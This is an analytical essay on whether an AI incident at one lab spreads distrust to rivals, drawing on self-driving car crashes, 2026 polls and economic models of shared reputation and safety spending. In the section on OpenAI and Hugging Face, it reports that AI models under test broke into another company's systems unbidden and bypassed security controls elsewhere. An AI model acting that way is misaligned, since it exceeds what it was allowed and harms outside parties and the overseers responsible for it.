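A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. Participants could do a paid task with a chatbot from lab A or lab B, then read either news of a failure at A or unrelated news. They would then rate both labs and AI in general, and choose A, B or no AI for a second paid task. If the news of A's failure lowered B's rating but led more people to choose B, the experiment would show both contagion and the competitive effect.

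The researchers could also vary the cause. Some participants would read that the failure came from a training method that both labs use, and others would read that A had switched off a safeguard. If people roughly follow Bayes' rule, B's rating should fall in the first case and barely move in the second. If it falls equally in both, people are treating the labs as alike whatever the cause, and a rival can't expect much protection from having been more careful.

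## Polls, markets and regulators after real AI incidents

People hear about a real AI incident alongside other news, and rivals and regulators can respond to it. Self-driving cars have the longest record of such incidents, because companies have tested them on public roads for well over a decade and the cars have sometimes hurt people.

### Uber's crash and the fear of self-driving cars

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. It was the first known case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian.

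A few months before Uber's crash, the motoring group AAA asked American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, and 63% said yes. When AAA asked again in April, the share had risen to 73%, according to *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicles Slips* (2018). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large between two samples of about a thousand people. AAA didn't ask about any particular company, so if the crash caused the rise, it made people more afraid of a technology that many other companies were also developing.

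Earlier surveys make this less convincing. The share was 75% in 2016 and 78% in early 2017, so April's 73% looks like a return to normal, and the 63% just before the crash may be the outlier. A Tesla driver using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, also died in a crash five days after Herzberg, so AAA's respondents in April could have been reacting to either company.

Regulators and rivals disagreed about whether the crash reflected on companies other than Uber. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests and let other companies continue, while Boston asked another company, nuTonomy, to pause. Toyota and Nvidia voluntarily stopped their road tests. John Krafcik, then head of Google's sister company Waymo, said Waymo's cars would have handled the situation. By Roehm and Tybout's reasoning, this denial was well timed, because anyone reading about Uber's car was likely to wonder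 about Waymo's. Nine months after the crash, Waymo began charging passengers for rides in the Phoenix suburbs, near where Herzberg died.

Federal investigators later blamed a distracted safety driver and a poor safety culture at Uber, which had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. These findings support Arizona's decision more than Boston's. But safety drivers at any company could get bored, so the crash was also some evidence about the other companies that relied on them.

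### Cruise's withdrawal and Waymo's growth

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

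Waymo ran the same kind of service on the same streets. Less than two months before the crash, the state had allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides around the clock. Yet the department left Waymo's permits in place, and Waymo reported growing from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 250,000 in April 2025. This fits Naumovska and Lavie's finding that the closest rivals can gain from a scandal.

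Some of that growth had nothing to do with Cruise, because Waymo was adding cars and cities. Waymo also had a waiting list in San Francisco until June 2024. When more people want rides than a company can supply, a scare could put off thousands of them without reducing the number of rides, so the early figures can't show whether Cruise's crash drove away any of Waymo's customers.

Public fear didn't visibly rise either. In AAA's surveys, 55% of drivers were afraid of self-driving vehicles in early 2022, 68% in early 2023 and 66% in early 2024. The 13-point increase came in the year before the crash, and fear fell by 2 points over the year that included it.

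Waymo could also thrive while two-thirds of American drivers were afraid of its product, because well under 1% of Americans can account for a few hundred thousand rides a week. A company can't ignore what everyone else thinks if it needs most of the public as customers, or needs their legislators not to restrict it.

Distrust probably stayed with Cruise partly because the worst accusation, that it had withheld information, was against its managers. California could also suspend Cruise's permits and leave another company's in place, which showed the public whom it held responsible. AI labs in the United States need no such permit to release a chatbot, so regulators have no equally visible way to punish one lab while clearing another.

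### OpenAI, Hugging Face and what followed

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, though OpenAI had not told them to. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

When Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, nobody yet knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI admitted the following week, on July 21, that the agent was its own, according to Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. For several days, readers had no company to blame, so they could only distrust AI in general.

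Anthropic then disclosed incidents of its own. For the hospital administrator, this second disclosure matters a great deal. In her invented numbers, one lab's failure raised the chance that the technology is hazard-prone from 20% to 56%. A failure at a second lab raises it to

(0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

or 86%. If her supplier is a third lab, its risk for the year has gone from 18% to 32% and now to about 44%. She should discount this somewhat if Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's made it look, since a lab that searches hard will find more than one that doesn't.

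Other companies seemed more worried about legislators than about customers. On July 24 many of them, including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Google added their names later, and Anthropic did not sign. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that on July 27 dozens of companies led by Nvidia announced an alliance to build open-source security tools.

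The models that attacked Hugging Face were not open, but many people in the industry think open models are only three to six months behind, and users can sometimes remove their safeguards. The signers expected the government to judge their products by a failure of someone else's. OpenAI also signed the letter, so it could hardly have served to distance the other signers from OpenAI.

On September 25 OpenAI said it had notified "dozens of third parties" about cases in which its models might have bypassed security controls or disrupted a website or service, according to *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes* (Marcus, 2026). Marcus is a longstanding critic of OpenAI, but he was quoting the company's own account. Four days later The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the attack about poor monitoring during tests. The executives replied that testing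 had to move quickly so the models could come out on time, according to the passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026).

An ignored warning suggests a failure by OpenAI's management, which should make distrust less likely to spread to other labs. But ignoring it to meet a release date should make distrust more likely to spread, since every lab has release dates to meet.

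### Whether opinion of AI changed

The simplest comparison uses a question that pollsters asked before and after July. In late May, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked American adults, "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" YouGov (2026) then reported answers to what appears to be the same question from a poll that began four days after OpenAI's admission. The table also includes results from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

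| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Too quickly | Too slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | 63% | 2% |
| The Economist/YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 65% | 1% |
| The Economist/YouGov | July 25–27 | 63% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | Published October 8 | 64% | 8% |

The table shows no obvious change in July. The two Economist/YouGov polls are the most comparable, because the others differ in wording or method. Given the sampling error in both, the change from May to July could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3.

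Trust didn't fall in those polls either. In May, 7% said they trusted AI to make ethical decisions and 75% said they didn't. In July, 11% said they did and 73% said they didn't. A break-in by AI agents is unlikely to have made people trust AI's ethics more, so the small rise probably reflects who answered or which questions came just before.

Many people may not have heard about the break-in by July 25, but that can't explain AP-NORC's result, which came after two months of further news. The share saying "too quickly" also had room to rise, since more than a third of respondents in May had not chosen that answer. A better explanation for at least part of the stability is that the question doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who thought AI was moving a bit too fast in May and found it frightening by August would give the same answer both times.

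Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that opinion of AI had improved. In September, 42% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 51% unfavorably. In a survey on October 1–5, just after OpenAI's admission about third parties and the report of ignored warnings, 46% viewed it favorably and 45% unfavorably, a net shift of 10 points in AI's favor.

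Some of this may be chance. If each poll questioned about 1,000 people, sampling error alone would produce a swing of 8 points or more about one time in twenty. The results for older men look especially doubtful. Among men aged 55 and over, favorable views led by 10 points in December 2025, trailed by 10 in September and led by 12 in October. Republicans followed almost the same path. It seems more likely that September's sample was unusually hostile than that older men changed their minds twice in under a year. If so, October's recovery partly reflects an unrepresentative September sample, and the September poll is weak evidence that the summer's incidents drove opinion down that far.

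An earlier Navigator Research poll, apparently the one from December 2025, found that 49% viewed AI favorably, a higher share than in either later poll. Opinion may have worsened over the year, but these polls don't show in which month.

Several well-known surveys published after July can't show how OpenAI's admission on July 21 affected opinion, because the pollsters asked their questions before it. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives the dates of five surveys with carefully drawn random samples. On September 16, Pew published its finding that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, but it had asked on June 22–28. Gallup asked in early May, Quinnipiac in March, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center finished on July 19. Only Ipsos asked after the admission, on October 9–13. It found that 17% thought AI was extremely bad for society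 and 2% thought it was extremely good, but a single result can't show a change.

In a separate Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The March poll results that Roser cites came from a different question, about whether AI would do more harm or more good.

Opinion was also getting worse before the incident. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes toward AI had worsened after two years of improvement. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling firm Morning Consult, found that the share of people who don't trust AI at all rose by 9 points between August 2025 and May 2026, to 36%. If that trend of about a point a month had continued, a poll in September would have found about 4 points more distrust than one in May, even if OpenAI's models had never left their test.

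The same caution applies to anger. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. The incident happened only a few weeks before the end of that period.

News coverage turned more fearful. *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026) describes the media analysis firm CARMA's review of 3,481 articles. From July to September, fear outweighed excitement for the first time, by 38% to 32%. That period includes OpenAI's incident, but also September's public warnings from AI executives. In Navigator Research's October survey, 83% of Americans were hearing news about AI, but about a third of respondents said good and bad stories were equally common. A trade journal's media review may therefore give its readers a gloomier impression of AI news than the public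 has.

Meanwhile, the share of Americans who said they used AI at least once a week rose from 49% in December 2025 to 56% by October 2026, according to Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026). Even among people with an unfavorable view of AI, 35% reported using it.

The increase doesn't prove that the incident had no effect on use, because use was already rising. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans using AI daily or weekly for personal activities rose from 26% in April 2025 to 37% in November. Without the incident, Navigator Research's figure might have reached 58% instead of 56%. But there is no sign of a drop like the one toy companies saw at Christmas 2007, probably because AI is harder to replace than a wooden train and because the people who used a chatbot in July were not the ones it had harmed, and it still did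 what they used it for.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Researchers can't tell from a poll about "AI" whether OpenAI's failure hurt Google. They would need ratings of each company from before and after July, collected with the same question and the same kind of sample. No public poll seems to provide these for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together.

The best starting point is The Harris Poll's (2026) survey of corporate reputation, which ran from February 13 to March 3. Opinion of OpenAI had already become more partisan by then. Republicans scored the company 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). Anthropic, which the survey included for the first time, had a gap of only 1 point (The Washington Times, 2026). If OpenAI's overall score later falls, comparing the parties could help explain why. A security failure should bother both Republicans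 and Democrats, whereas a fall only among Democrats could be a reaction to the company's politics.

Harris scores each company using only people who say they are familiar with it. For an AI lab, that excludes many Americans. When Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked in May for strong feelings about six AI companies, most respondents had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. A Caltech survey of registered voters found that 96% had heard of Google, 74% of OpenAI and 47% of Anthropic. In Navigator Research's October poll, 65% were unfamiliar with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and 83% with Anthropic's, Dario Amodei.

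Someone who has never heard of Anthropic can't think worse of it when she reads about OpenAI, because Anthropic isn't "accessible" to her, in Roehm and Tybout's terms. She may still lower her opinion of AI in general, and apply that opinion to Anthropic when she first hears of it. She also can't switch to a company she doesn't know, so the competitive effect should mainly benefit Google. That would match YouGov's (2026) ranking of AI tools, in which 33.7% of recent users preferred ChatGPT, 18.2% Google's Gemini and 6.1% Anthropic's Claude. But the ranking doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind after July.

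Navigator Research also asked about AI companies as a group in a poll of competitive congressional districts, with results dated July 1. In those districts, 23% viewed the companies favorably and 65% unfavorably. The 23% isn't comparable with the 46% who viewed AI favorably in October, because the two polls asked about different things and surveyed people in different places, so the higher figure doesn't show a recovery. The 65% shows that AI companies as a group already had little goodwill to lose in those districts before the Hugging Face attack became public.

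### What investors did

Investors had almost no way to trade on the July incident, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private and Google's parent, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising.

There was more evidence to observe in November, but more was also happening at the time. *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026), published on November 14, reported that Nvidia's shares had lost nearly 25% of their value in about two weeks. The fall began with a report about chief executive Jensen Huang's links to a suspected Chinese spy, and Huang later resigned after revelations about affairs. Nvidia's board re-hired him two weeks later, according to a question in YouGov's *On Monday, the board of Nvidia announced it had re-hired Jensen Huang* (2026).

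Most AI labs depend on Nvidia's chips, so the company's troubles could lower share prices across the sector. An event study of any AI safety news from that fortnight would mostly measure how investors felt about Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

Pandey also reported that Anthropic would probably go public at a valuation roughly $600 billion below what investors had imagined a few months before. The summer's incidents, including Anthropic's own, may not explain the drop, because investors were also asking whether the industry's spending would ever pay off, and early hopes for a famous company's share sale are often inflated. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on November 19, their first day of trading, which put the company's value at about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

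Investors gave an enormous valuation to a lab with recent security incidents. They might have paid more in a year with fewer incidents, but nobody can observe what they would have paid.

### Regulators treated the labs as a group

The July incident reached beyond OpenAI most clearly in regulation. In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the investigation had started that summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that later in October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies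 had received similar demands.

Anthropic had incidents of its own to explain, so its part in this isn't purely contagion. The demands to other companies look more like contagion, though the agency may know things about those companies that the public doesn't. Either way, an investigation costs money and takes up management time, even if it clears the company.

Congress has gone further in proposing rules for the whole industry. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that by early December, members had put forward three major bills or draft bills on the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab releases an advanced model. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside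 the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to outsiders.

That last provision nearly describes what happened to Hugging Face. But it would also apply to labs whose models have never attacked anyone, just as the 1962 drug law applied to companies whose drugs were safe.

Still, the pressure for regulation predates the OpenAI incident in July. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll by a think tank that favors stricter rules, asked 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11 how the government should review advanced models. 65% supported mandatory review before release, and 22% preferred to let companies choose whether to take part. One question noted that White House officials were already considering an executive order on formal safety reviews. The poll mentioned cyberattacks and bioweapons several times, which may have made mandatory review more popular, but the OpenAI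 incident can't explain the result because it happened later.

In August, Rutgers asked Americans about their attitude to AI regulation and found that 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to encourage innovation. AIPI's 65% came from asking likely voters about one specific policy, so the lower Rutgers figure isn't evidence that support fell.

Public support has also been high for too long to explain the timing of the bills. The November elections explain more of it. Democrats won control of Congress and planned a large number of AI bills for January, according to Pandey, and some populist Republicans were keen to join them. The incident may have mattered most because it gave legislators a concrete example and made the voluntary safety accord that the White House announced in September look inadequate.

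### Blame without an incident

On November 13 a failure in the US air traffic control system led to the longest nationwide ground stop since the September 11 attacks. Some people, including Secretary of Homeland Security Markwayne Mullin, blamed AI. There was no public evidence for this, and *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop* (Greenwood, 2026) gives neglected maintenance and the loss of experienced staff as more likely causes.

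Greenwood also thinks that huge numbers of people now believe AI was responsible and will go on believing it. She cites no poll, so this is a guess. The suspicion is easy to understand, because the news had already put AI on people's minds when something else broke. Three days earlier, the Federal Aviation Administration had promoted an AI system that advises air traffic controllers, and people had spent four months reading about AI agents breaking into computers.

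An AI company can't avoid this kind of blame by being careful, and it can't easily deny involvement in a failure that nobody has linked to it by name. If enough people blame AI anyway, the public will remember each unexplained outage as another AI incident.

### Separating July from everything else

Americans who had grown more suspicious of AI by mid-November had many possible reasons, and many of these predated the Hugging Face attack. Some came from AI executives. In April, Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) described Amodei warning of a serious employment crisis just after Anthropic had unveiled a model so powerful that only a few partners could use it. Altman called this "fear-based marketing". In September Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. Someone who became frightened that month might have been reacting to OpenAI's break-in or to Amodei's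 call, and the break-in may have been one of his reasons for making it.

In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Pandey, who counts this as part of AI's crisis of trust. But the votes would probably have gone much the same way without the OpenAI incident in July. An Economist/YouGov poll had already found in May that 60% of Americans would oppose a new data center in their community, with 24% in favor. People near a proposed site worry about electricity bills and water, which the incident didn't affect.

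The effect of Anthropic's own incidents is the hardest to separate from the effect of OpenAI's. If Americans now trust Anthropic less, they might have generalized from OpenAI or read about Anthropic's incidents. Later reports often covered the two companies together, as when Axios wrote in September that both were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Comparing people who have heard of the Hugging Face attack with those who haven't wouldn't solve the problem, because people who follow the news closely also see more of the other bad stories. In a Navigator Research poll, 71% of them said they were hearing negative things about AI, against 60% of people who follow the news passively.

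Google would be a better test than Anthropic, as long as it has no similar incidents of its own to report. Nearly everyone has heard of Google, and its chatbot is an obvious alternative to ChatGPT. If Harris repeats its survey in early 2027 and OpenAI's score has fallen while Google's has held steady or risen, the damage will have stayed mostly with OpenAI. If both scores have fallen, the next step is to check whether Google also lost ground on matters unrelated to AI, because people who rate Google are also rating its search engine, phone and video site.

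## Models of how shared blame changes spending on safety

If Google loses customers because of a security failure at OpenAI, OpenAI doesn't have to compensate Google, so it has no financial reason to count that loss when it decides how much to spend on safety. Economists have modelled the same problem for airlines, apple growers and large companies, and a few have recently modelled AI developers. A model can only show how labs would behave if its assumptions were true, but there is little other evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that competition might push labs to spend less on safety while concern for their reputation might push them to spend more, and that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

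### Who pays for an incident

Suppose an incident at lab A would cost A 50 and each of its three rivals 10 (the numbers are invented). Cutting A's risk of an incident by one percentage point is worth 0.5 to A (1% of 50) and 0.8 to the whole industry (1% of 80). A will turn down a safety measure that costs 0.6 per point, even though the four labs together would gain from it.

In this example, contagion doesn't change A's incentive to spend on safety. Cutting its risk by a point is worth 0.5 to A whether or not its rivals would also lose from an incident. A would lose 10 from a rival's incident whatever A does, so that possibility doesn't affect its budget either. A therefore spends the same amount as it would without contagion, which is now too little for the industry as a whole.

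If the rivals instead gained 10 each by picking up A's customers, the industry would lose only 20, and a one-point cut in the chance of an incident would be worth 0.2 to it. A would still pay up to 0.5, which is more than the cut is worth to the industry. That may not be too much for the public, because neither figure includes the harm to people injured in an incident.

### A business that can only fail once

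Lab A has less incentive to spend on safety if a rival's incident can destroy the business A is trying to protect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that an "AI Three Mile Island" could devastate the entire sector. In the most extreme version, four labs each have a business worth 100 that survives the year only if none of them has an incident.

Suppose each of A's rivals has a 10% risk, independent of the others. The chance that all three get through the year is 0.9³, or about 73%. In the other 27% of cases A loses its business however careful it has been. Cutting its own risk by one point is therefore worth

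100 × 0.01 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.73

to A, and not 1. Each rival gains the same amount, so the cut is worth about 2.9 to all four. If each rival's risk is 30%, A's gain falls to

100 × 0.01 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.34

So each lab has less reason to be careful when its rivals are careless. Suppose every lab has a 30% risk and can pay 10 to reduce it to 10%. Whether this is worth the money depends on how many other labs do it.

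| Rivals that have paid | Value to a lab of paying 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.9 |
| One | 8.8 |
| Two | 11.3 |
| Three | 14.6 |

A lab gains by paying for safety if all the others pay, but loses by paying alone. It is therefore stable for every lab to pay, and also for none to. The labs do much better if they all pay, because each can then expect to end up with 55.6 after subtracting the cost, compared with 24.0 if none pays. A lab that paid alone would end up with 20.9. But if two labs paid, the third would gain by joining them, and then so would the fourth.

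*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions for this kind of tipping when firms differ. *Interdependent Security: A General Model*, also by Heal and Kunreuther, describes the smallest group whose investment would tip everyone else into investing, and shows that no cheaper group could do it.

The competitive effect works the other way. Suppose a rival's incident leaves A's business intact and sends A an extra 30 worth of customers. If each of the three rivals has a 10% risk, A can expect a business worth 109 as long as it avoids an incident itself, so cutting its own risk by one percentage point is worth 1.09. If each rival's risk is 30%, the same cut is worth 1.27. Riskier rivals would therefore lead A to take more care, because it would gain more by staying in business when they failed.

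### Airlines and computer networks

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies this problem with a model of airlines that must decide whether to screen the bags they check in. An airline that screens its own bags is still exposed to bombs in bags transferred from other airlines, which it has no time to inspect. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a transferred bag.

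In an example with two airlines, an explosion costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline. If the other airline screens, screening saves 200, which is more than it costs. If the other airline doesn't, screening saves only 180, because there is a 10% chance that a bomb from the other airline would cause an explosion anyway. So either both airlines screen, at a cost of 185 each, or neither does, at an expected cost of 280 each.

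This result depends on assuming that a second bomb adds nothing to the damage. If losses added up, screening would save each airline 200 whatever the other did, so both would screen.

More airlines would barely change the result, because a bomb explodes on only one plane. With ten airlines, screening saves about 181 even if no other airline screens. But a computer virus can spread from one machine to all the rest. With the same probabilities, Kunreuther and Heal's formula implies that protecting one machine out of ten saves only about 77 if the other nine are unprotected, and the saving approaches zero as the network grows. Bad news about AI is more like a virus, since one incident can hurt every lab at once.

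They also apply the idea to branches of a single company. One trader in Singapore destroyed Barings, a British bank, and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed largely because of what its Houston branch did. Careful work at other branches couldn't save either company. A branch that expects another to ruin the company has less reason to be careful itself.

A small penalty can move everyone to the better outcome. With two airlines, a fine of just over 5 would make screening worthwhile even for an airline whose partner doesn't screen, because it exceeds the difference between 185 and 180. Both would then screen, so each would save 95 and neither would pay the fine. A fine of 3.2 would do the same for the four labs. An industry association could also make safety a condition of membership, as the nuclear and chemical industries had already tried to do.

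Kunreuther and Heal also consider making an airline pay for the damage its bags do to others, but they point out that investigators needed many months to trace the Lockerbie bag. Assigning the cost of lost trust would be harder still. Even for Volkswagen's scandal, economists changed their estimates of the cost to other German carmakers between versions of their study.

### Free riding on a shared name

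A shared reputation can also decline without any disaster. Shoppers often can't tell which grower produced a Washington apple, so they judge it by the Washington apples they have eaten before. *Collective Reputation and Quality* (Winfree and McCluskey, 2005) treats this reputation as a common resource, like a fishing ground. A grower who sells a mediocre apple for the price of a good one uses up some of the reputation that all the growers share.

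Their model has N identical firms, each selling a fixed amount, and customers who can't trace quality to a particular firm. The price depends on the group's reputation, which gradually moves toward the group's average quality. A firm bears the full cost of improving its own product but changes the average by only 1/N of the improvement. In the long run, firms stop improving quality at the point where

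extra price = (1 + rN/s) × extra cost

Suppose firms discount future profits at a rate r of 5% a year, and reputation catches up with quality at a rate s of 50% a year. A single firm would then turn down any improvement that returned less than $1.10 for each dollar it cost. With four firms, each would turn down any improvement that would return less than $1.40 per dollar if all four made it. With a thousand firms, the threshold would be $101.

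The figure for four firms may be much too low, because it assumes that firms expect their rivals' quality to rise one for one with the group's reputation. Winfree and McCluskey infer this from the fact that quality equals reputation in the long run, but that equality doesn't show how much rivals' quality changes when reputation changes. If firms expect their rivals' quality not to respond at all, the figure is $4.40. Quality still falls as the group grows, so Winfree and McCluskey's main conclusion holds on either assumption.

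The growers' behavior fits the model. Apples stored for more than nine months can lose acidity and crispness, and the industry persuaded the state to restrict sales of the previous year's crop after October 1. Evans Fruit, a packing company, sued, and a judge ruled in its favor in 2002. The growers as a group wanted old apples off the shelves, but an individual company could still profit from selling them.

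In the model, a minimum quality standard makes every firm better off because it also binds the others. Firms could instead threaten to lower their own quality if one of them cheats, but carrying out the threat would damage the reputation they wanted to protect. Some large packers take a third approach and put their own stickers on their apples. A firm keeps the full reward for improving its quality if customers can trace that quality to it.

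### Why a bad reputation can last

Customers usually know something about individual suppliers, but not everything. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models a group of suppliers in which some are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest do whatever is most profitable. Each customer decides whether to trust a supplier with valuable work or give it less sensitive work. The customer may learn that the supplier has cheated before, but otherwise has to judge it by the group.

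Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheating saves a supplier 10 a year and customers' trust earns it an extra 40. Customers discover past cheating half the time, and suppliers value next year's money at 90% of this year's. If customers trust any supplier with no known record of cheating, each year of cheating costs an expected 0.9 × 0.5 × 40 = 18 in lost work. That is more than the 10 it saves, so suppliers do better by staying honest. But if customers distrust everyone, an honest supplier gives up the 10 and gets nothing for it. Profit-seeking suppliers will then cheat, so the customers' distrust turns out to be justified.

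Tirole next supposes that an unusual temptation leads all these suppliers to cheat once. Their records are now tarnished, so they have less to lose by cheating again. Newcomers have clean records, but customers can't distinguish them from older suppliers whose cheating went undiscovered. With the numbers above, a newcomer earns more by cheating from the start if customers would take at least 11 years to trust newcomers again, even in the best case. Next year's newcomers face the same suspicion, and trust never recovers. A one-year crackdown doesn't help, because customers are still suspicious when it ends.

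The Chinese milk scandal has some of these features, since new dairy firms suffered more than established ones and passing an inspection didn't help. But a permanent loss of trust seems unlikely for the largest AI labs, because anyone choosing among four or five suppliers can look up what each did in 2026. The danger is greater for a startup that sells an AI tool to hospitals, since hospital administrators may have no way to tell it from startups that have hidden their failures.

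### When a shared reputation makes firms more careful

A firm with an excellent reputation of its own may see no reason to keep investing in quality. Neeman, Öry and Yu (2019), in *The benefit of collective reputation*, show that a shared name can prevent this. They model two firms, either of which may be incompetent. Only a competent firm can invest in quality, and customers remember the last two results.

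Suppose customers think each firm has an 80% chance of being competent. Only a competent firm that invests can make a good product, and it succeeds 90% of the time. If a firm sells under its own name, a single success proves that it's competent. Customers will then blame its next failure on bad luck, so it can save money by not investing. If two firms share a name, a success proves that one of them is competent, but not which one. Customers then put the chance that they are dealing with a competent firm at 94% after a second success and 71% after a failure, so the firm still has a reason to invest.

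Neeman and colleagues find that free riding outweighs this benefit in the long run. In the example above, where a success proves competence, a shared name works better if customers start out optimistic and firms care enough about the near future. If customers start out pessimistic, firms invest more under their own names.

The pattern is different if a competent firm that invests never fails, so that a failure proves incompetence. A firm selling under its own name may give up after one failure. A shared name leaves some doubt about who was responsible, which gives the firm a reason to keep trying. The shared name then helps when customers start out pessimistic, again provided firms aren't too patient.

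AI seems closer to this second case, because serious incidents should be rare at a careful lab and the public is already suspicious. But the shared name works by hiding which firm failed, and reporters usually find out which lab had an incident. Also, firms in Neeman and colleagues' model share either a name completely or nothing, whereas labs have both their own brands and the shared reputation of AI.

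A shared name may be more useful to companies that customers would otherwise know nothing about. Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues (2011) point out in *The Economics of Collective Brands* that a small producer may sell too little to build a reputation alone. A shared name gives customers more evidence about past quality, which can make investing worthwhile, although it also encourages free riding.

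### Large labs and careless rivals

Free riding is a smaller problem for a lab that owns most of the industry. Suppose the four labs' businesses are worth 400 in total, but one is worth 280 and the others 40 each, and every lab has a 10% risk. Cutting any lab's risk by one percentage point is still worth about 2.9 to the industry. The large lab receives 2.0 of that, or 70%, while each small lab receives 0.3. If a safety measure costs 1 per percentage point at every lab, only the large lab will pay for it.

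The large lab would also gain 2.0 if a small lab cut its risk by a point, so it could profitably pay for the measure there too. Labs of equal size can also have a reason to pay for safety at another lab. Suppose each of four labs has a business worth 100, and three have a 10% risk while the fourth has a 30% risk. Each of the three safer labs would gain 0.73 from a one-point cut at the riskiest lab, but 0.57 from a one-point cut at its own. If both cuts cost the same, a safer lab would therefore gain more by paying for the one at the riskiest lab.

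Labs could act on this by sharing security tools or test results. They could also press for binding rules, because a rule that made all four labs pay 10 for safety would raise each lab's expected value from 24.0 to 55.6. But a lab that helps a rival may later lose customers to it, and a lab that expects to profit from a rival's failure has no commercial reason to help. A large lab may also support strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply, so its support isn't good evidence that it fears shared blame.

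### Recent models of AI developers

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies labs that share the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all their businesses. Although the shared loss comes from a catastrophe rather than distrust, each lab still bears only part of the damage it may cause. Each also wants to develop stronger models before its rivals, because the leader is more likely to win a commercial prize.

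In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a rule that maximized their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. The 75% and the racing speed are assumptions, so the comparison between causes is more useful than the forecast.

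If each lab still ignored the risk to its rivals but speed no longer helped it win the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12%. If each lab instead counted all the risk it created but kept competing for the prize, it would fall to 33%. So making a lab pay for its rivals' losses would help a lot, but labs would still race. Gan also finds that the voluntary safety accord that labs signed at the White House in September 2026 wouldn't slow them down, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

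*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines ordinary accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. Several agencies pay one provider for the same model, and each can train it further to make accidents rarer. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its competitors. With four agencies whose services are moderately similar, the paper's formula implies that an agency gains twice as much from reducing its accident costs as the industry does. Agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits, as lab A did when its rivals gained from its failure.

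The provider may spend too little on safety because its work benefits every agency, but it can recover only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. Tsoy leaves out contagion, so the agencies' high spending depends on customers blaming the right agency.

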